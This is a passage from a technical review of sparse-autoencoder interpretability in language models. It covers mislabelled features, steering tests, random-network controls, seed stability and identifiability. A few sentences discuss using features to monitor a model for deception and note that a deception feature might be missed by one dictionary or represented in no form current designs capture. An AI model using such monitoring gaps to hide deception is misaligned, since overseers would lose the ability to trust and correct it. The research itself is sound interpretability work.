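Yet the feature passes a steering test. After the prompt "My favorite drink is", steering at strengths of 10, 20 and 30 produced fluent text about coffee. At −20, a sentence about people lowering a coffin at a funeral changed to one about a casket. The meaning stayed the same, so the feature seems to influence a piece of spelling rather than the concept of coffee or coffins.

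Two other features had similar problems. One, labelled as being about Morocco, was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Steering with it changed the answer to a question about North Africa from Algeria to Morocco, but it also led the model to continue "My day starts" with "in the morning". The other, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on "exposure" in photography, and negative steering removed the word from a text about cameras.

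In each case, a simpler description ("the letters coff", "the word exposure") fits both the activations and the steering results. The labels are wrong, but each feature does respond consistently to something. The different effects in different contexts also make sense if steering mainly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, as Shafran and Geva found. Steering towards words beginning with "mor" would favour "Morocco" in one sentence and "morning" in another.

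Another layer 18 feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison". Ronge and colleagues consider it too sensitive to context to be interpretable under this label. "Whatever someone is drinking" would fit better, and would also fit the steering results, in which the model wrote about water, wine and beer. But that description comes from the same few examples it explains, so it needs testing on new texts.

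Some features looked wrong regardless of their label because they were active on almost every token. Ronge and colleagues list six that were active on more than 90% of tokens, including one for climate change that was active on 96.67%. That feature has high recall for climate change but almost no precision, like the always-active component in the earlier addition example.

They also list eight features with very high activations, from 100.5 to 245, on a marker that opens every text. They consider some activity there unsurprising because the training texts included this marker, but He and colleagues excluded its activations when they trained the SAEs. The high values may only show that an SAE behaves unpredictably on vectors unlike those it was trained on. Two of these features still steered text roughly as their labels suggested.

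### Five coffee features in one layer

More than 150 features across the 32 layers have labels that mention coffee. Five are in layer 18, and Ronge and colleagues tested whether the labels distinguish these five from one another. For each feature, they wrote a list of ten terms that fitted its label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the drinks feature and "Latte art" for the café feature. They then measured every feature's activation on all 50 terms, rescaled the results and added them up for each list.

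If the labels were accurate, each list should have activated its own feature most strongly, but only two of the five did. Choosing a feature at random for each list would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The main coffee feature scored 2.02 on its own list but 4.16 on the list for "coffee and its cultural significance", where the intended feature scored 1.09.

The test shows that the labels describe the features poorly, but not that the features are interchangeable. The test terms came from the labels, and many were unusual phrases without context, such as "Bitter comfort" and "Espresso diplomacy". A feature that activates only on a word preceded by "cup of" was therefore unlikely to activate.

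The steering results in the appendix distinguish the features more clearly. At high strengths, the feature for coffee's cultural significance produced text about tea leaves, estates and grades, so it may have more to do with tea than with coffee. The café feature produced text about laptops, reading and places to sit, and the main coffee feature produced text about beans, grinders and mugs.

Some of the differences disappeared at low strengths. At a strength of 2, three of the five features changed the favourite drink to coffee, and the sentence that followed was almost the same in each case. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that features whose directions closely match a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests using such related features together. Overlap between features is therefore less of a problem for steering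 than for finding one feature per concept.

### Steering by strength and layer

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect. They present this as an impression, not a measurement. The appendix gives a more detailed picture for "My favorite drink is", which the unsteered model completed with a margarita:

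| Strength | Layer 6, "references to coffee" | Layer 18, main coffee feature | Layer 19, "references to coffee" | Layer 29, "references to coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Margarita | Margarita | Margarita | Margarita |
| 2 | Margarita, with coffee mentioned | Coffee | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee | Margarita |
| 10 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| 20 | Broken text | Partly garbled | Coffee | Coffee |
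| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee |
| 50 | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text |

The late feature needed a larger push but then worked at three of the strengths tested, so it was not weak. One likely reason it needed more is that activation vectors grow longer as successive layers add to them, which makes the same push relatively smaller in a late layer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, therefore scale steering strength to the length of these vectors. At layer 19 of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length was about 35, and they used strengths only up to 10. A strength of 30 would add a vector nearly as long as the one it changes.

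The features' directions may also differ in length. Although He and colleagues describe rescaling them to length 1, *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 among 40 features in Llama Scope. Unless the steering software corrected for this, the same nominal strength could add a vector more than twice as long for one feature as for another. Some of the fragility that Ronge and colleagues describe may therefore come from the units in which they measured strength.

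Other results are harder to explain this way. A tennis feature changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, tea at 6, and tea followed by broken text at 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.

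Chance could explain some of these changes, because each setting has only one continuation. The paper prints two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", despite the fixed seed. If the model's text can change without steering, a switch from baseball to soccer at the lowest strength is weak evidence about the tennis feature. Repeating each prompt a hundred times would show whether steering makes soccer more likely.

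Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did find such a switch with many samples. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Pushing it in the negative direction replaced the disclaimers with fluent text in a collective "we" voice. A feature can therefore have different effects at different strengths, so testing it at only one strength may give the wrong impression of what it does.

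Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared features with random directions, a control missing from the study by Ronge and colleagues. When they suppressed three features at once in a Qwen model, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text. Random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount caused this in 6 of 2,400 answers. Without such a comparison, one cannot tell whether broken text results from a particular feature or from any disturbance of that size.

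### Weaknesses of these SAEs and of SAEs in general

We cannot estimate how often SAE features fail from eighteen hand-picked features out of a million. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not representative, but argue that a few easily found failures are still a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. This is a reasonable objection to trusting a feature because of its label, but it does not show that a carefully tested feature would be unreliable.

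Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, randomly sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of tokens on the list.

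Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores of the last third. The mismatch between activation and steering therefore also occurs outside Llama Scope. But a low input score doesn't prove that a feature fails the coactivation condition. A feature that was active on "barista" and "espresso" and promoted "coffee" could have an input score of zero, even though its activation tracked the concept of coffee well.

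Llama Scope may have weaknesses of its own. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that each correspond to a single word. In Llama 3.1 8B, this significantly lowered the word's score in 31 of 32 layers. But when they read predictions directly from the layer they had changed, the word's rank stayed within about twice its earlier value for 98% of features. The figures were 71% and 62% for two Gemma 2 models with a different family of SAEs, so the rest of the layer seems to replace Llama Scope features more easily. However, the models also differed, and a Gemma 3 model with the second family of SAEs reached 91%.

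Ronge and colleagues did not ablate any features. Negative steering is a poor substitute for ablation because it can push a feature's activation below zero, which never happens in ordinary use. Their results therefore do not show that the model needs these features to write about a concept.

The evidence against automated labels applies to SAEs in general, since studies of other models and SAEs have found similar results. Sensitivity to steering strength is also a general problem, but it is not specific to SAEs, because it affects steering with other kinds of vector too. The high activations on the opening marker are evidence only against these SAEs, or against using them on an input excluded from their training. The features active on almost every token may also be specific to Llama Scope, because six examples cannot show how common such features are in other SAEs.

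### Universality across models

Ronge and colleagues draw conclusions about Anthropic's work from results on Llama by assuming universality, the idea that different models learn similar features. In the strong version, all models converge on the same basic features. In the weak version, which Ronge and colleagues adopt, features also depend on the task, training data and architecture, and models converge only to the extent that these are similar.

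The weak version is more plausible but supports the comparison less. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B differ in training and probably in size and architecture. Anthropic's largest SAE also had about a thousand times as many features as each SAE in this study. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in an SAE with a million features corresponded to eleven narrower features in an SAE with 34 million. A small SAE may therefore combine concepts that a larger one separates. But as SAEs grow, absorption becomes more common and sensitivity falls.

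Direct evidence of universality is limited. Cho and colleagues found that 24% of single-word features in GPT-2 small had a counterpart in a Gemma model. They matched features by the similarity of their automated labels, which is risky because these labels are often misleading. For example, the three Llama features labelled "references to coffee" behaved differently even though they came from the same model.

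The argument that labels need checking does not depend on universality. One feature that has a convincing label and is active on coffins is enough to show it, even if Claude's features behave differently. But claiming that Anthropic's own features are equally fragile would require testing them.

### Interpreting features or controlling outputs

Ronge and colleagues conclude that research should prioritise predicting and controlling what a model writes over interpreting what its features represent. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without fully understanding how the drugs work. For features, this would mean testing what changing a feature does, and how reliably, before studying what activates it.

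A feature's effect on the output was a useful guide to how well it would steer. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score on *AxBench* rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The benchmark's scores for LoRA, which needs labelled examples, were 0.602 and 0.580.

The wider conclusion does not follow. The study did not test any method of control that works without interpretation, so it cannot show that such a method would be more reliable. Some uses of features also involve no steering. For example, someone monitoring a model for deception needs to know what activates a feature, and they cannot learn this from how amplifying the feature changes the output.

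The best reply is that output tests cover only the prompts that someone thinks to try, and knowing what activates a feature helps to choose them. The feature that was active on a text about coffins looked like a good coffee feature when judged only by its effect on the favourite-drink prompt, where it gave fluent results over a wider range of strengths than the main feature. Its activations on the coffin text were a reason to try the funeral prompt, where steering removed a word unrelated to coffee.

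## Whether SAE features belong to the network or to the dictionary

Llama 3.1 never computes a coffee feature. During inference it computes activation vectors, and the feature's value exists only if a researcher passes one of those vectors through an SAE trained afterwards. A neuron is different, because its value is a step in the network's own computation. To claim that the network itself has a coffee feature, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the direction is more than a convenient way of describing the vectors. Three kinds of evidence would help:

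- Use by later layers: changing the activation along the feature's direction has a specific effect on the output. Even this can mislead if the change works through a normally dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments.
- Independent recovery: SAEs with other starting points, sizes, training data or designs find the same direction.
- Absence from controls: the same procedure does not produce equally good features from a network that has learned nothing, or from a dictionary of random directions.

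### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. For two of these versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but in one of them they kept the trained vectors assigned to tokens. A third version used the weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which destroyed all information about the text.

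The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels with the fuzzing test described earlier. For the largest model, scores for the trained network and the random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Scores for the trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models.

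One explanation is that text is already sparse before a network processes it, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input vectors have the form $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse. A random weight matrix $W$ turns them into

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse $z$ and a new dictionary, $WD$. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random two-layer networks seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even increase it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the token "coffee" in a network that has learned nothing about coffee, and a language model can label it correctly.

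A high score is evidence of learning only if it is more common in trained networks than in random ones. For example, if 80% of features from a trained network and 75% from a random one had good labels, a good label would multiply the odds that a feature came from the trained network by only $0.80/0.75 \approx 1.07$.

The features did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, but in the random networks most features stayed tied to one token or a few. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on the whole position, so a network that merely preserves its input does not make the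 concept easy to find. The random-network results are therefore a more serious problem for features that follow single words than for abstract ones, and average label scores combine both kinds.

### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. Their main tests used SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions kept their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions stayed random. The soft-frozen version let the dictionary directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.)

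The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones. In one comparison, they reproduced 79% of the variance in the activations, while ordinary SAEs reproduced 85%. Their automated labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They also did as well on a test of causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). In this test, swapping features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

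However, a soft-frozen direction can still be partly learned. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned part of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore point much more towards a concept than a random direction typically would, and its encoder can still learn when the feature should be active.

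The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they did worse on two tests, explaining only 58–60% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.63 on causal editing. But when a probe could use only the best feature for a concept, the frozen-decoder SAE reached 0.70 accuracy, the same as an ordinary SAE, and the frozen-encoder SAE reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With so many candidates, some feature will match almost any concept by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to select which features to swap, so supervised search can partly make up for poor features, as it did in Wang and Veitch's experiments on attention heads.

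Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs as such. A score on any of these tests means little without the score of a random dictionary of the same size for comparison.

### Features that recur across random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they looked for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest average similarity,

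$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \cos\!\left(w_i, w'_{\pi(i)}\right),$$

where $w_i$ and $w'_j$ are directions from the two SAEs and $m$ is the number of features. They matched the encoder directions and the dictionary directions separately. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs.

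Some of the unmatched features had clear labels. One, which was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label score of 0.865 but an alignment of only 0.10 with its assigned partner in the other SAE. A feature with a good label may therefore not reappear in another training run.

How much this matters depends on which features fail to recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 top-k SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only dictionary directions. Most features recurred in almost all of the other runs or in almost none.

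Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Removing unstable features changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even though the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for their lower frequency. Of the automated labels for unstable features, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The stable features are therefore better candidates for parts of the network, since they are recovered independently and also affect the output.

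The unstable features were not pure noise, because together they covered similar regions of activation space in different runs. Suppose one SAE describes a four-dimensional subspace with the four coordinate axes, and another uses these directions:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The two sets span the same subspace, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none would count as shared. Here the subspace may be a property of the activations, while the choice of directions within it depends on the seed. The evidence for this is suggestive, but the region was large, with an effective number of dimensions about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features.

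More training data also makes features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction and single-feature probing scores were already close to the reference's at 5 million. Two dictionaries can therefore score about equally well while having few features in common.

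### Dictionaries of different sizes

The designer of an SAE also chooses how many features it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of atomic units, which can't be divided into smaller ones. They tested completeness by inserting features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

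An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768 features, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction was usually worse on inputs where these unmatched features were active.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a sum of about four others. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into directions including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the unexplained 45%.

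Sparsity encourages compound features, which combine variables that the network represents separately. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Larger SAEs have room for these combinations, so increasing the size does not necessarily bring the dictionary closer to the variables that the network uses.

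Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest reply to these results. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of atomic features, a well-trained SAE that is too small for all of them still recovers the most common ones. An SAE with $m$ features approximately recovers atomic feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, the sum covers all the features that are less common than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that no two features always occur together and that the number of active features is set appropriately. It predicts that larger SAEs should keep many of the smaller ones' features while adding rarer ones.

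Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores sparsity, the overlap was at most 15%. General features could also return in larger dictionaries, as the best feature for texts beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes.

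That dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. This may help reconcile the two studies. Leask and colleagues' SAEs averaged 35 to 44 active features as the dictionary grew from 768 to 98,304 features, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionary grew. Some compound features may therefore result from allowing too few active features. This may not hold in models that generate text, and even in the embedding models about 30% of the smaller SAEs' directions did not persist.

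### When the true directions are identifiable

Disagreement between dictionaries can mean that no single right answer exists or that training failed to find it. Identifiability is the mathematical property that separates these cases. Suppose every activation vector is exactly $h = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the true directions and at most $k$ entries of $z$ are non-zero. Without the limit on $k$, the answer could never be unique, because for any invertible matrix $R$,

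$$h = Az = (AR)(R^{-1}z).$$

Sparsity can exclude most of these alternatives, because $R^{-1}z$ usually has many non-zero entries. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a decomposition essentially unique if every other one, $A'$ and $z'$, satisfies

$$A = A'\Pi\Sigma, \qquad z = \Sigma^{-1}\Pi^\top z',$$

where $\Pi$ reorders the features and $\Sigma$ rescales them. Neither change affects which concepts the features follow, apart from their order and units.

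Recovery depends on three main conditions:

- Sparsity: $k < \mathrm{spark}(A)/2$, where the spark is the smallest number of columns of $A$ that are linearly dependent. If two different sparse vectors $z$ gave the same $h$, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $A$ would map it to zero, which this condition forbids.
- Variety: the data must contain enough combinations of features at different strengths. If two features always occur together at fixed strengths, no method can separate them from activations alone.
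- Optimisation: training must find the best solution, or come close to it. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a separate requirement in their own theorem.

In the earlier example with bridges, chess and Arabic script in two dimensions, any two directions are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. A decomposition is therefore guaranteed to be unique only when one concept is active at a time. The vector for bridges and chess together, $(0.5, 0.87)$, is also the vector for Arabic script at strength −1, and only requiring strengths to be nonnegative rules out the second reading.

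*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitably chosen vectors are enough to recover $m$ features uniquely when $k$ are active in each vector. For 10 features with two active, this is 4,050 vectors. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it is about $10^{363}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee unique recovery for a real SAE.

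Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show that SAEs can miss identifiable features. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at once. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so the sparsity condition allows up to 50 active directions. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of activity. When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The batch top-k SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance, and two other designs also recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, top-k SAEs recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

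Better algorithms may close part of this gap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method that adapts the encoder's biases recovers all the true features when the data follow a particular statistical model.

Peng and colleagues also prove a stronger uniqueness result that does not require knowing the number of features in advance. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features, and any dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice as many active ones. The theorem does not cover the coloured shapes, where nine combinations need one active feature instead of two, because it requires the strengths of blue and square to vary independently. A single "blue square" direction fixes their ratio, so it cannot describe both a pale, sharp square and a vivid, blurred one. If the strengths never vary, the combined direction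 is a good description. So whether real features are compound depends partly on how much their strengths vary, which one can measure only after choosing the features.

### The geometry that each SAE design assumes

The design of an SAE affects which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual encoders apply a linear map and then, in effect, move the result to the nearest point in a set of permitted values. For a ReLU SAE, this set contains all vectors without negative entries; for a top-k SAE, it contains only those that also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. The set determines the shape of the region where a feature can be active, so a feature can match a concept only if the concept's activations fill a region of that shape.

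| Design | Where a feature is active | What it assumes about concepts | Different numbers of dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Allowed |
| Top-k | Within a range of angles | Concepts differ in direction, and each has the same number of dimensions | Not allowed |

For example, doubling an activation vector in a top-k SAE without biases doubles every encoder output and leaves their order unchanged, so the same features stay active. Such an SAE cannot have separate features for "warm" and "hot" if the two differ only in the length of the vector. A ReLU SAE can have a feature that is active only above a certain length, but not one that is active only in a middle range, as in the earlier example of "lukewarm". A fixed $k$ also gives a simple concept as many active features as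 one that varies in several ways, such as refusal in a language model.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these limits on artificial data and on real activations. They also designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension, and it identified concepts that the other designs missed. Because an SAE's design affects which concepts it finds, independent recovery is harder to interpret as a test. Two top-k SAEs may recover the same feature because they share an assumption, and a top-k SAE and a ReLU SAE may recover different features even though each describes part of the activations correctly. Recovering a feature with designs that make different assumptions is therefore stronger evidence that it belongs to the network than recovering it with different seeds of the same design.

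### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a unique and stable dictionary might not describe the features that the network uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. It argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

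Two networks could produce exactly the same activations for coloured shapes at one layer but use them differently. For example, later layers in network A might use colour to answer questions about colour, and shape to answer questions about shape, while later layers in network B store a separate name for each combination of colour and shape. An SAE trained on this layer, with the same seed and settings, would learn the same dictionary for both networks. If it learned a "blue square" feature, that feature would match a variable in B but not in A. More data and a better optimiser would not change this, because the difference lies in the later weights, which the SAE never uses.

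Two results described earlier fit this argument. PolarBERT's two output networks relied on different features of the same vectors, and Makelov and colleagues' SAEs mostly missed the repeated name, although GPT-2 relied on it.

The objection does not prove that SAE features fail to match the network's variables. Training shapes the activations and the later weights together, so the activations may well be arranged to suit the network's later computations. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one author agrees that the argument is not conclusive, but adds that a network need not use every structure present in its activations. Interventions can provide evidence about which structures it uses. In network A, changing only the colour part of the vector should change answers about colour and leave answers about shape alone, whatever the dictionary contains.

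A network may also contain no set of human concepts to recover. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network could compute entirely with atomic variables that people would not find especially interpretable. A method that recovered these variables perfectly might then produce worse labels than an ordinary SAE.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose, like Leask and colleagues, respond pragmatically to their own negative results by treating an SAE as one useful way, among several, of dividing up activation space. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes to find one that suits the task. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this view, since SAEs with very different features often performed about equally well.

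This is a good reply if the claim is about how well the feature performs. If a feature detects requests for weapons with high precision and recall on new texts, a monitor can use it even if no other SAE contains it. If changing a feature reliably changes the output without side effects, it is useful for steering whether or not the network uses its direction as a unit. Neither use requires the claim that the network has a "weapons feature".

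Other uses do depend on what the network contains. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list every feature of a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. A list that changes with the seed cannot support that guarantee. An auditor who finds no deception feature in one dictionary might find one in another trained with a different seed. The network could also represent deception in a form that none of these designs can capture.

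## Concepts spread over several components

When no single component meets the conditions for representing a concept, a small group may still meet them together. A claim about a group needs a rule for combining its components and a limit on their number.

### Feature splitting

Suppose a text contains the word "bank" 200 times, 150 times for a financial institution and 50 times for a riverside. Three SAEs of increasing size might divide these uses as follows:

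| SAE | Features active on "bank" | Best single feature for the financial sense |
|---|---|---|
| Small | One for every use of the word | Precision 0.75, recall 1 |
| Medium | One for finance, one for rivers | Precision 1, recall 1 |
| Large | Central banks (60 uses), high-street banks (70), bank robberies (20), rivers (50) | Precision 1, recall 0.47 |

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a broad one as the SAE's dictionary grows. In absorption, by contrast, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Whether a split helps depends on the concept. For example, the medium SAE is best for finding mentions of financial banks, and the large one is best for central banks.

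The large SAE still represents the financial sense. A researcher can replace "this feature represents financial banks" with a claim about a group, such as "at least one of these three features is active on 98% of the financial uses and 1% of the others". This claim has a budget of three features. A dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 5.9 trillion groups of three, so the researcher should test the chosen group on fresh text and repeat the search with shuffled labels for comparison.

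Ablating the high-street feature alone should affect fewer than half of the financial uses, so the researcher has to ablate all three features together to test whether the network causally relies on the group.

Real groups of components can be much larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a language model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, so switching to SAE features does not necessarily reduce the number of components needed.

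### Days of the week

Other concepts vary continuously or form a cycle. Language models place the days of the week roughly in a circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. If the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is day 0, the vector for day $j$ is

$$h_j=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right).$$

A single direction cannot represent this arrangement. Along a direction that points at Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday have the same readout, 0.62. Every other direction also places some distant days closer together than some neighbouring days.

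An SAE can represent the circle with two features, A and B, whose directions are the two axes. Their activations are the coordinates plus 1, so they are never negative, and the decoder's constant term subtracts the 1.

| Day | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Wednesday | 0.78 | 1.97 |
| Thursday | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0.57 |
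| Saturday | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Sunday | 1.62 | 0.22 |

Both features are active on every day, so neither represents Wednesday, but together they reconstruct all seven days exactly. If a researcher removes B, the network can no longer distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday.

The SAE could instead have seven features, each with one day's vector as its direction. Removing one would damage only that day's representation. The sparsity penalty is lower for this version, because each day needs one active feature with an activation of 1, whereas A and B are both active and their activations add up to 2 on average. But to see that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, a researcher has to know which features belong together and compare them.

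### How SAEs represent curved structures

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied how SAEs represent manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They filled sentence templates with different values of one concept, such as temperature, year, day or colour, and plotted the layer 19 activations along the main directions in which they varied. The activations for days formed a cycle. Those for colours formed a curved surface, with hue running around a circle and lightness as a further dimension.

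Bhalla and colleagues then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the related output words changed smoothly and predictably, which suggests that the network uses these structures. Smoothness alone would be weak evidence, because small changes to an activation usually have small effects on the output. A stronger test would compare a path around the circle from Monday to Thursday with a straight line across it. The path should take the output through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the line passes near the centre, where the activation only weakly indicates any day.

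Their definition of success includes a budget. A set $S$ of features captures a manifold if

$$\left\lVert h-\sum_{i\in S}z_i\phi_i\right\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } h \text{ on the manifold, with } |S|\le k,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $k$ is the number of features allowed. For a manifold in a flat space of a few dimensions, such as the plane that contains the circle of days, the natural choice of $k$ is that number of dimensions. Features A and B would pass with $k=2$. This is a definition of representational localisation only, because it does not require later layers to use the features.

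An SAE can fail to capture a manifold with a small group of features in two ways. In shattering, almost entirely separate sets of features cover different parts of the manifold, as with the seven features for days of the week. In dilution, the features overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found both on artificial data, which they made by placing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Top-k SAEs with 512 features captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, redundant features became active at each point.

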